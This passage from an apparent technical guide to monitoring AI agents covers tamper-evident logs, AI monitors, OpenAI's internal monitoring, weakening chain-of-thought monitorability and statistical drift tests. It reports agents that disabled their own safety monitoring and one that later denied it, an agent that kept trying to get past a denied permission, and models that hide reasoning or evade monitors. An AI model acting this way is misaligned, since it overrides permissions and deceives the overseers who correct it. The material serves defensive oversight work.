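| Create a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The verifier raised no false alarms. The 90% figures depend on the choice of positions, because one of the ten was the last event in the log, where no later event could reveal a change. These tests confirm that the software works as the mathematics predicts, but they are weaker evidence of how it would work in a real company, since the log was synthetic. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not compare their system with signed digests or timestamping services, so they have not shown that the blockchain is worth its extra complexity.

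### Storing the record before acting

A system works faster if it sends a payment first and writes the log entry in the background. But if the computer crashes in between, the money has gone and no record exists. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, argues that no queue or cryptographic proof can remove this gap. The insurer's software should therefore write the entry, wait until storage confirms it, and only then release the payment. A crash can still leave an entry for a proposed payment with no recorded result, but the insurer then knows which payment to ask the bank about. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), the surrounding software must commit the evidence to an append-only store before it allows the action.

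A record reported as "written" may not be on disk yet, because an operating system often holds new data in memory for a while first. Beshane's prototype gives the calling program a signed receipt showing whether the record has reached durable storage. Beshane compared the options on an Apple M4 Pro computer with four parallel workers.

| Before it returns a decision, the system | Median delay | Decisions per second |
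|---|---:|---:|
| Keeps no record | 0.001 ms | 1,717,597 |
| Hands the record to the operating system | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Waits for durable storage | 16.0 ms | about 242 |

Waiting for storage made each decision more than a hundred times slower. Adding workers did not help, because the prototype writes records one at a time to preserve their order. With eight workers, the median delay rose to 32 milliseconds and throughput stayed near 243 a second. This hardly matters for the claims agent, which takes one action every 8.6 seconds on average. A platform with thousands of actions a second would need a different design.

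If a write fails, the prototype stops accepting requests, so a full disk could halt the insurer's claims handling. The insurer might accept a halt to payments but let the agent continue to read documents. If a program never receives its receipt and sends the same request again, as commonly happens, the prototype returns the original decision without adding a second record.

Beshane rebuilt the system because an earlier paper on it had reported performance that the released code did not reproduce. The new benchmark followed a preregistered plan, which makes its results more credible, but they come from one computer and one simple policy. Durable storage on a single machine does not protect against a fire or a stolen disk, so the insurer needs a copy elsewhere.

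### Keeping the logger out of the agent's reach

An agent that can run code with the same permissions as its logger may be able to delete entries, stop the logger or use its signing key. It could do so without intending to deceive anyone. For example, an agent told to free up disk space might delete the log. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents running on its models had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring.

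The logger should therefore run under a separate account, preferably on a separate machine, and copy each request at a point the agent's actions must pass through. The agent should have no permission to change the log and no access to the keys. The same reasoning applies to people, so in the insurer's case the team that runs the claims agent should not also administer its log. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites two controls from NIST's security catalogue, one on dividing duties between people and one on protecting audit information from alteration. Schneier and Kelsey noted that a machine with a constant, reliable connection to a trusted machine can send each entry there as it occurs and does not need their key scheme.

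The program that runs an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools, and usually writes the log as well. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. They then added a hash chain to one harness and made it write false records in 28 runs. The harness left out a reply from the model in half of the runs and added a made-up sentence in the other half. All 28 records passed the chain's check, because nobody had changed them after the harness wrote them.

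Dai and colleagues also found a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejected some of the model's replies, such as those containing several tool calls, without recording the reply or the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the records looked complete.

They found the missing replies because their test environment kept a second log outside the harness, at the points where it called the model and acted on its surroundings. Comparing the two logs shows which entries the harness left out (those only in the outside log) and which it added falsely (those only in its own). In a test whose rules they had fixed before the records existed, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. Readers who had only the harness's log did far worse, though on a different set of records. The best AI reader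 noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly suspected 5% of the clean records, while a panel of people noticed 37% and wrongly suspected 10%. The agents worked on programming tasks in a controlled environment, so an insurer with many suppliers should expect more mismatches with innocent causes.

### What a verified log leaves unproved

A log can pass every check and still lack an event that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this by comparing two possible histories. Suppose that in one history the claims agent makes 412 payments in a day, all with a reviewer's approval. In the other, it also makes a 413th without approval, and the harness never logs it. The log, its hashes, its signatures and its witness statements are identical in both cases, so no method that reads only the log can tell which history occurred.

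The insurer needs to compare the log with a record from another source, such as the bank's list of payments, and check each for entries missing from the other. A single unapproved payment disproves the statement that a person approves every payment, but supporting that statement requires an outside record complete enough to reveal any exception. Even a mismatch may need investigation. In Zhao's teaching example, a mail gateway shows four emails where the agent's signed log has three, but a person with access to the same account could have sent the fourth.

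A stronger arrangement would follow Certificate Transparency, under which browsers are eventually meant to refuse certificates that do not appear in a log. This would force issuers to log them. The insurer's bank could refuse any payment request that lacks an inclusion proof. Denied claims are harder to cover because they produce no payment, and a claim that the agent ignores may produce no record at all. To find ignored claims, the insurer would have to compare the log with an independent list of incoming claims.

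The entries may also have been false from the start. If the sub-agent misread the kitchen policy and logged "covered up to €5,000", the hash will still match the mistaken entry. Beshane's prototype records the user, model and time that the calling program supplies, but does not verify them. An approval in the log shows that somebody used a reviewer's account but, as Zhao notes, not what that person understood.

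Tamper evidence also does not show that anyone has read the log, because witnesses compare roots without reading the entries. Crosby and Wallach argue that nobody can detect tampering in a log that nobody examines. If the insurer collected valid witness signatures every night for a year while its monitor continued to miss 20 harmful actions a day, the log would contain intact records of 7,300 harmful actions that nobody had noticed.

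## Turning logs into monitoring signals

The insurer's reviewers can read only 3% of what the claims agent logs, so software has to pick out the entries they should read. It can apply fixed rules, compute counts and rates, or pass the logs to an AI monitor.

### Rules, rates and AI monitors

A fixed rule checks each entry against a condition that somebody wrote in advance. The insurer could hold every payment to a bank account it has never paid before, which would have stopped the kitchen invoice. The rule takes very little computation, and an auditor can run it again on old entries and get the same answer. But it would also hold payments to customers who have changed banks, and it would pass a forged invoice that used an account the insurer had paid before.

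Counts and rates describe the agent's work as a whole, and rates depend heavily on the denominator. Suppose the agent closes 3,500 claims a week and refuses 700 of them, or 20%. The next week it leaves open 350 disputed claims that it would previously have refused, so it refuses 350 of 3,150 closed claims, or 11%. The agent appears more generous, but claimants have received no more money. The insurer would need to count open claims as well. It also needs a statistical test to tell a real change in a rate from ordinary variation.

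An AI monitor can check for problems that are hard to express as a rule. The insurer's software gives a second model the trace, the relevant parts of the oversight policy and a description of what to look for. The model returns a category, a severity and a short explanation, and the software sends the case to a reviewer if the result passes a threshold. The monitor could detect that a refusal letter cites an exclusion missing from the customer's insurance policy. But it may give different results when run twice on the same trace, and because it reads the same documents as the agent, hidden text in an invoice could mislead both.

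Each monitoring signal should have separate fields for severity and likelihood. A queue sorted by likelihood alone would put a €100 payment with a 90% chance of fraud ahead of a €50,000 payment with a 30% chance, even though the expected loss is €90 for the first and €15,000 for the second.

A monitor should also give more weight to recorded tool calls and their results than to the agent's description of its work. ABC News reports that in the incidents OpenAI disclosed in October, one of the agents that had weakened the company's monitoring later denied doing so.

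### Single actions and whole sessions

A monitor can evaluate each action separately or a session as a whole. Suppose the claims agent receives a message asking it to change a customer's email address, makes the change, and an hour later sends a medical report to the new address. Each action is routine on its own, so the danger is visible only to someone who sees both and notices that the message came from a stranger.

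Scoring actions one by one also makes a false alarm more likely in longer sessions. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, a harmless session of 20 actions has an 18% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.99²⁰), and a harmless session of 200 actions has an 87% chance.

A monitor that scores whole sessions can miss one harmful action among hundreds of ordinary ones, and the reviewer won't know where to look unless the monitor also names the entries that led to the score. If the monitor waits until the end of the session, it has the most context but can no longer prevent anything. If it rereads the session after every action, it can step in early, but over 20 actions of equal length it reads about ten times as much text as it would in a single reading at the end. The insurer could run quick checks on every action and have the monitor read the full session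 before any payment or letter leaves the company.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

OpenAI runs a monitor of this kind on the coding agents its employees use. These agents can access some company systems, inspect the code behind safeguards and in some cases try to change it. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports what the company disclosed about the monitor in March.

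The monitor uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking model. It receives the full history of a session, including messages from the user, the developer and the agent, the agent's chain of thought, and every tool call with its output. It looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules. Within 30 minutes after a session ends, it assigns a category and a severity and alerts staff to suspicious cases. People see only those cases, and OpenAI argues that this limits how much of its employees' work others read. The company would like to make the monitor fast enough to check actions before they happen.

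In five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of traces. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden plan.

The monitor covered at least 99.9% of internal traffic. The uncovered traffic came mainly from custom or local set-ups. It could still include many sessions, since 0.1% of 30 million would be 30,000, or thirty times the number of moderate alerts. Agents in unusual set-ups may also behave differently from other agents.

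The alerts helped OpenAI find causes. It concluded that its agents were sometimes too willing to work around restrictions to complete a user's request, and it found no evidence of motives beyond the task. One agent repeatedly tried to get past a denied permission before complying, and OpenAI found that the wording of its own instructions had encouraged this. After it rewrote the instructions, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

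### What employee reports can and cannot show

OpenAI also compared the monitor's alerts with problems that employees had reported independently. The monitor had flagged all the reported interactions, and others that nobody had reported. This is good evidence that it catches the sort of misbehaviour that people notice. The evidence is weaker for other misbehaviour, because employees report what they can see, so their reports are not a random sample of all misbehaviour.

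Suppose agents misbehave in 200 sessions, of which 50 are obvious and 150 are hard to spot. Employees report ten of the obvious ones, and the monitor flags all 50 obvious sessions but none of the others. The monitor has caught everything the employees reported and 40 more cases, the same pattern OpenAI describes, yet it has missed 75% of the misbehaviour. Comparing the monitor's flags with employee reports can't reveal this, because sessions that both missed appear in neither list.

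The number of reports also matters. Even if ten reports were a random sample, a monitor that misses a quarter of all cases would have about a 6% chance of catching all ten (0.75¹⁰).

OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure the false negative rate on open-ended real traffic and needs more targeted tests and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. In one such test, an agent tried to sabotage changes to a program, and the latest monitor performed perfectly. However, OpenAI says the test was easier for the monitor than real use in several respects.

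The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) met the same difficulty when it used an AI monitor to count how often models cheated in its evaluations. Its staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives. To estimate how many cases it missed, they then ran it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. AISI rightly presents its counts as lower bounds, because even those examples include only cheating that somebody was able to find.

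### The pause in mid-2026 and what followed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a failure of the company's safeguards. OpenAI had given some employees access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying, and it took unwanted actions that pre-deployment tests had not covered. Many of the safeguards approved or blocked one action at a time, and OpenAI found that each step could look acceptable even though the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

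The company paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that follows a session while it runs. The system it described in March read whole traces only after a session had ended, which is too late when a session lasts for days. The new monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects what happened and decides whether to let the model continue. This limits the damage from a false alarm, but it leaves the decision to someone who wants the task finished. An insurer could send the alert to a reviewer who has no stake in how quickly the claim closes.

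OpenAI also turned the incidents into new evaluations, and reports that better results on them correlated with safer behaviour in deployment. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained the model to retain them. It showed users more clearly what the model had done and when the monitor had intervened.

To check the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The company reported that the safeguards caught considerably more than before and judged everything they missed to be low in severity, but it gave no counts. The model may not have repeated its original actions, because its behaviour varies and the reconstructions were imperfect. More importantly, OpenAI tested the safeguards on the incidents that had prompted it to build them, so the result is weak evidence about how they would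 handle new kinds of failure. OpenAI restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had deliberately made the monitor cautious at first and was still adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

A critic on the blog thezvi praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing the details, but objected that it had not explained why the earlier system caught the problem only after the fact, or how the new one would catch behaviour that nobody had anticipated. The critic also argued that better monitoring does not remove the model's tendency to ignore restrictions. OpenAI did train the model to take fewer unwanted actions, but the objection about unanticipated behaviour still stands, because a monitor that can interrupt a session is useful only if it recognises the problem in time.

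OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) reports that the company had added more layers by late October. The lowest layer consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that detect patterns in a model's internal computations. Above them are an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI evaluates the system using recorded incidents, simulated attacks, red-teaming and audits of current internal traffic. The audits could begin to fill the gap that employee reports leave if they include sessions that no monitor flagged.

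### How many flags are right

About seven in ten flags from the claims agent's first monitor were wrong. Suppose the insurer buys a better monitor, with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%. On a day with 100 harmful actions and 9,900 harmless ones, it flags 90 of the harmful actions and 99 of the harmless ones, so 48% of its 189 flags are right. The reviewers can check all 189 and have time for 111 other cases.

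In general, if p is the share of actions that are harmful, a the false positive rate and b the false negative rate, then

precision = p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

The same monitor gives very different results as p changes.

| Harmful actions a day | Correct flags | False alarms | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 990 | 91% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 189 | 48% |
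| 10 | 9 | 100 | 109 | 8% |

If the insurer improves its agent until only ten actions a day are harmful, the reviewers face about eleven false alarms for every correct flag. A manager who looked only at precision would think the monitor had failed, even though the agent had become ten times safer. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a rise in precision from 48% to 91% may look like progress when harm has increased tenfold.

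With ten harmful actions a day, catching every one of them would raise precision only from 8% to 9%. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% would bring precision back to about 47%. The insurer could do this by raising the monitor's threshold, but the monitor would then usually miss more harmful actions.

*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) scores monitors with a metric that doesn't depend on the base rate. The metric is the share of true cases that a monitor detects multiplied by the share of other cases that it correctly passes. The insurer's new monitor would score 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.89 in every row of the table. A monitor that flags everything, or nothing, would score zero. This makes the metric suitable for comparing two monitors, but the insurer can't use it to work out how many reviewers to employ.

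A 1% false positive rate would produce 100,000 false alarms on ten million harmless traces. OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of traces, so at that severity it wrongly flagged fewer than one harmless trace in 10,000. A monitor usually has to let doubtful cases pass to keep false alarms this rare, and OpenAI cannot yet measure how many of those cases were harmful.

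Layered checks can make a low false positive rate less expensive to achieve. In the insurer's case, a first check that costs little to run might forward 95 of the 100 harmful actions and 990 of the harmless ones. A stronger model that costs more to run would then read only those 1,085 actions, 11% of the traffic, and flag 90 harmful and 99 harmless ones, for the same total of 189 flags. The second model can't catch the five harmful actions that the first check missed, because it never reads them. Two layers also help less than their separate error rates suggest if the same features mislead both.

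### Visible reasoning as a weakening signal

OpenAI's monitor reads the agent's chain of thought as well as its actions. The reasoning can reveal what the agent plans to do before it acts, or why it took an action that looks harmless. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that monitoring the reasoning can work far better than monitoring only actions and outputs, but warned that this advantage might be fragile.

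A model's written reasoning will remain a useful monitoring signal only if the model needs it for difficult tasks and cannot freely choose what it reveals. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that several leading models struggled to follow instructions about what their reasoning should contain, which is encouraging for the second condition. Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but control declined with more training after the initial stage and with longer reasoning.

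By November the company was less optimistic. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, studied models' ability to do without written reasoning and their ability to control it at different stages of development. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training could do more without written reasoning, and some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and training on text written by other models could both increase a model's control over its reasoning. Wang and colleagues call these abilities imperfect proxies, since a model that can hide its reasoning may not do so, but they still conclude that reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable.

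If models' chains of thought become harder to monitor as the models get better at predicting text, developers would find this hard to avoid, because predicting text well is the main aim of initial training. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers further evidence that the two go together and asks every leading developer to publish how its own models compare.

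AISI has reached a similar conclusion from its tests of new models. Its researchers had given a warning in May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), which used 25 expert interviews to assess how the means of overseeing AI were likely to change. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make agents monitorable were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Monitorability here means how easily a monitor can catch an agent doing something undesirable. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines it more broadly, as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended.

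凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. For the best model AISI had tested previously, the equivalent figure was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, although they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI had told them to leave the content out, so the tests don't show how often models do this without being asked.

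AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers typically have one leading AI model review both the actions and the reasoning of another. If the reasoning becomes less informative, the monitor has to rely more on the actions, which don't fully make up for the loss. In simulated tests, recent models got past a monitor given only the actions more often than earlier models did, although it caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning.

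Axios reports that OpenAI's Astra writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors, a change OpenAI says it did not intend (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). According to The Stack, an independent review by AISI, included in the model's documentation, also found Astra more opaque than earlier models. In the same documentation, OpenAI lists monitoring full traces, including chains of thought, among its internal safeguards for the model.

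The insurer would see less of the model's reasoning than OpenAI, because providers often withhold the full reasoning from their customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared what several providers offered in May 2026. OpenAI returned only summaries and a count of reasoning tokens. Anthropic could return the reasoning or a summary, but some of its models returned neither by default. A summary may leave out the sentence a monitor needs, and the insurer has no original to compare it with.

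The insurer should therefore find out how much its monitor depends on the reasoning. It could run the monitor twice on the same known harmful traces, once with the reasoning and once without. If the monitor caught 90 of 100 with the reasoning and 60 without, the insurer would know that it could miss up to 30 more if a model update shortened the reasoning. The insurer should also log whether each trace contained any reasoning, so that nobody mistakes an empty field for evidence that the model did nothing harmful.

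*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish such measurements. It treats monitoring a model's reasoning as a chain of five conditions and gives an indicator for each. The last condition, that the monitor catches the harm, fails if the monitor is too weak or colludes with the model it watches. When several indicators worsen together, the earliest broken condition shows where monitoring first failed. Finding that point matters because a better monitor can't recover a plan that the model never wrote down.

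The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its final output. The method doesn't use a monitor's verdicts as a reward, so it avoids teaching the model to satisfy the monitor. It improved monitorability in all three models they tried, whose reasoning had become less useful after different kinds of training, including training against a monitor. These were test models, so the method may not work on the largest commercial systems. A deployer that rents a model would usually have to ask the provider to apply such training.

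## Statistical tests for drift

Monitoring signals vary from day to day even when nothing has changed. If the insurer's reviewers reject or change 12 of 300 proposals on Monday and 17 of 300 on Tuesday, the agent may have become worse, or the difference may be due to chance. A statistical test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. Rao and colleagues list drift detection among the open problems in monitoring deployed systems, partly because the term covers several kinds of change.

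### Five kinds of drift

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish et al., 2026) reports the consensus of an expert group that the UK's medicines regulator convened. It distinguishes covariate drift (a change in the inputs), target drift (a change in how often each outcome occurs) and concept drift (a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes). When humans supervise an agent, drift can also come from changes in the agent itself or in its reviewers.

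| What changes | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Inputs (covariate drift) | After a storm, flood claims rise from 5% to 20% of all claims |
| Frequency of outcomes (target drift) | Forged invoices rise from 1% to 3% of all invoices |
| Relation between input and correct answer (concept drift) | A court rules that policies cover slow leaks, so a refusal that was right in May is wrong in June |
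| System behaviour | The provider updates the model, and the agent refuses a claim it would have paid in May |
| Reviewer behaviour | Reviewers approve refusals that they would have questioned in May |

Authors draw the boundaries between kinds of drift differently. Rotalinti and colleagues count a new decision threshold in the model as concept drift, even though the truth about each case stays the same. One event can cause several kinds of drift at once. In their example, COVID-19 vaccination made the disease rarer and changed how likely an infected person was to die. They advise investigators to check first whether performance has fallen, then whether the population or the measurements have changed, and finally whether people have started to label cases differently. Checking in this order helps investigators find likely causes but does not prove which one was responsible.

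### Comparing two samples

The simplest test compares a recent sample with a baseline. For a single numerical variable, such as the amount claimed, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every amount, the test compares the share of claims at or below that amount in each sample. The test statistic D is the largest difference between the two shares. If 60% of baseline claims and 54% of recent ones are for €1,000 or less, D is at least 0.06.

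Whether a gap of 0.06 is surprising depends on the sample sizes, n and m. When nothing has changed, D exceeds 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)) in about 5% of comparisons. The insurer closes about 500 claims a day, so the limit for comparing one day with another is 0.086, and the test would miss the change. With a week of claims on each side, the limit falls to 0.033 and the test detects it. With a year on each side, the limit is 0.0045, and the test would flag differences too small to matter.

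Text needs a different method. Software can turn each customer's message into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers arranged so that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two sets of embeddings through a similarity score for each pair of messages:

MMD² = average similarity within the baseline + average similarity within the recent sample − 2 × average similarity between the two

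If the averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.12. If both samples came from the same source, all three averages would be about equal and MMD² would be close to zero. To estimate how large a value chance alone could produce, the software pools the messages, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates MMD², perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 50 of those splits give a value of 0.12 or more, the difference is significant at the 5% level. MMD can detect a new topic or tone that no single variable captures, but it misses anything the embedding leaves out, such as a changed digit in an account number.

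These tests become unreliable when the insurer repeats them every day. At the 5% level, a stable system produces about 18 false alarms a year for each variable, and 20 variables produce about one a day. The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. *AEGIS*, a framework for governing medical AI systems whose developers keep updating them, applies it to Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests. With 20 variables, each test would use the 0.25% level, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% on any one day but still allows about 18 days with false alarms a year. Limiting the chance to 5% for the whole year would require a level of about 0.0007% for each test, and the insurer would then miss many real changes. Testing each day separately can also miss small, persistent changes, because a deviation that recurs for ten days may never be significant on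 any one of them.

The usual limits also assume that observations are independent, but 20 actions on the same claim are not. Kaplan (2026) faced this problem in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, which measured how further training changed two models. Each of the main test questions came in six wordings, and Kaplan treated the question as the independent unit because answers to its different wordings tend to agree. Kaplan also compared two samples from the same unchanged model to see how much apparent drift was noise. The insurer could likewise compare pairs of weeks with no known change. If far more than 5% of those pairs give an alarm at the 5% level, its limits are too tight.

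Kaplan found that a single overall score would have missed the effects of harmful training, because they were concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour. The insurer's total refusal rate could likewise stay level while refusals doubled in one small region. Testing each region separately would reveal this but also produce more false alarms.

### Adding up small deviations

For simplicity, this example assumes that the insurer's 300 daily reviews are a random sample of the agent's actions. Reviewers override 4% of them, mostly for minor errors such as a wrong claim category. The daily rate then has a standard deviation of √(0.04 × 0.96 / 300), or about 1.1 percentage points. An alarm limit three standard deviations above the mean would be 7.4%, so 23 overrides in a day would trigger it. This limit catches large jumps but is slow to detect a lasting rise to 5.1%, because it uses only one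 day's data at a time.

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, carries the evidence forward from day to day:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − m − k)

Here x_t is the override rate on day t, m is the normal rate, and k is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from building up. The sum starts at zero and never falls below it, so a run of good days can't offset a later deterioration. The chart raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit, h. With k at half a standard deviation (0.57 points) and h at five (5.66 points), a rise in the override rate might look like this:

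| Day | Overrides | Rate x_t | x_t − m − k | S_t |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 13 | 4.33% | −0.24 | 0 |
| 2 | 15 | 5.00% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 17 | 5.67% | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 14 | 4.67% | 0.10 | 1.62 |
| 5 | 18 | 6.00% | 1.43 | 3.05 |
| 6 | 16 | 5.33% | 0.76 | 3.82 |
| 7 | 18 | 6.00% | 1.43 | 5.25 |
| 8 | 17 | 5.67% | 1.10 | 6.34 |

The chart raises an alarm on day 8, although no single day reached 7.4%. The sum has been above zero since day 2, which suggests the change began around then. The average rate over those seven days is m + k + S₈/7, or about 5.5%.

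Statisticians compare such rules by their average run length, the mean number of observations before an alarm. The statistical software company SAS publishes tables for CUSUM charts, and *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives matching figures for the three-deviation limit. The averages below assume one observation a day.

| Rule | Days to a false alarm | Days to detect a shift of half a deviation | One deviation | Three deviations |
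|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CUSUM for rises only | 931 | 38 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| CUSUM for rises and falls | 465 | 38 | 10.4 | 2.6 |
| Three-deviation limit, rises and falls | 370 | 155 | 43.9 | 2.0 |

The two-sided CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation more than four times as fast as the simple limit and raises fewer false alarms. The simple limit is slightly faster for large jumps, so operators often run both. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that k should be half the shift one wants to detect. That choice gives the fastest average detection of a shift of that size among all charts with the same average time to a false alarm. A smaller k suits smaller shifts but slows detection of large ones.

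After responding to an alarm, the insurer can restart the sum at h/2 instead of zero, so that the chart raises another alarm sooner if the repair did not work. For the two-sided chart, this cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 days to 6.4, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 days to 430.

The published averages assume independent, normally distributed observations and a known mean and standard deviation. Override rates meet these conditions only roughly. If Monday's claims are always harder, or the insurer estimated the 4% from a single month, false alarms may be much more frequent than in the table. The ISO standard *Control charts* covers charts for counts and for data in which one observation depends on the last. The insurer can also run its chart on past data and adjust h until false alarms are as rare as it wants.

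### When the reviewers change

A chart that detects only rises in overrides will not reveal that reviewers have stopped reading, so the insurer needs a second sum that grows when overrides fall: S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + m − x_t − k). Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, used CUSUM charts on both an AI system's outputs and its reviewers' decisions. They simulated the deployment of two commercial chest X-ray systems using past images from two organisations in Britain's National Health Service. At each site, four readers accepted or rejected the AI's findings on 180 X-rays over ten sessions in three months.

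Agreement with the AI did not change at one site. At the other, a regression over all four readers showed agreement rising from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth on the fitted curve (p = 0.02). No reader's chart crossed its limits, although one came close. With only 18 cases per reader in each session, a single chart contained too little evidence to confirm the trend in the pooled data.

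The rise could mean that the readers had begun to defer to the AI, or that they had learned when to trust it. Luis and colleagues could not tell which, because they did not compare the decisions with the correct diagnoses. *From model failure to system harm* cites evidence that attention declines in other settings, where clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat and respond less to repeated prompts from computer-aided colonoscopy. Fatigue can therefore appear as more acceptance when a system makes proposals and as less acceptance when it issues warnings.

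The charts of the AI's outputs raised four alarms. Luis and colleagues had set each chart to give a false alarm about 5% of the time but did not correct for the number of charts, so some of the alarms may have been due to chance. They could analyse the inputs and outputs at only one site, because the platform deleted the other site's raw data after 30 days, before anyone had extracted it.

### Tests that remain valid at any stopping time

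A CUSUM that averages 931 days between false alarms will eventually raise one even on a stable system. An insurer with 50 such charts would get a false alarm about every 19 days. Before taking a disruptive step such as suspending the agent, the insurer may prefer a test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often anyone checks the results.

One such test works like a series of bets against the statement that the override rate is at most p. It starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after every review by

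1 + b(x − p)

where x is 1 if the reviewer overrides the agent and 0 otherwise. The stake b must be between 0 and 1/p, so that wealth cannot become negative, and the insurer must choose it before seeing x. With p = 0.04 and b = 0.3, an override multiplies wealth by 1.288 and any other decision by 0.988. If the true rate is 4%, the average multiplier is 0.04 × 1.288 + 0.96 × 0.988 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate is higher, wealth tends to grow.

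The test raises an alarm when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a permitted error of α = 5%. Suppose 1,000 insurers, each with a stable override rate of 4%, start with €1 each and stop betting if they reach €20. The bets are fair, so their total wealth stays at €1,000 on average. No insurer's wealth can fall below zero, so on average at most 50 of them can reach €20. Each insurer therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, whether it checks after every review or once a month. If the true rate is below 4%, the bets lose money on average and the limit still holds.

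If the override rate is 5.1% from the start, this test typically raises an alarm after about 2,000 reviews, or a week. If the rate rises to 5.1% only after 100 stable days, the alarm would take roughly another 100 days, because wealth shrinks to almost nothing during the stable period and has to recover before it can reach 20. The insurer can avoid this delay by dividing its initial wealth among tests that start on different days, for example by giving the test that starts on day n a share of 1/(n(n + 1)). These shares add up to 1, so the 5% limit still applies to the total. The test that starts on day 101 gets a share of only about 1/10,300, but it would typically bring the total to 20 in about four weeks.

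Resetting wealth to 1 whenever it falls below 1 would detect drift even faster, but the test would then be a form of CUSUM, with no lifetime limit on false alarms.

### Harmless shifts and missing answers

A significant result shows that the data have changed, but not that the system now makes more mistakes. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services used to predict which chronically ill patients would need hospital care. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring detected a change in the results of one blood test, lactate dehydrogenase, caused by a new testing kit. The test was not important enough in the model for this change to affect the final score much.

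A technical change can also do serious damage. Rotalinti and colleagues cite a breast-screening system in which a software update to the mammography equipment tripled the number of women recalled for further tests, although the AI model had not changed. They also point out that a model can continue to rank cases correctly while more cases score above the decision threshold. If a storm raised the claims monitor's output from 278 flags a day to 600, the reviewers would fall behind even if the monitor's error rates stayed the same.

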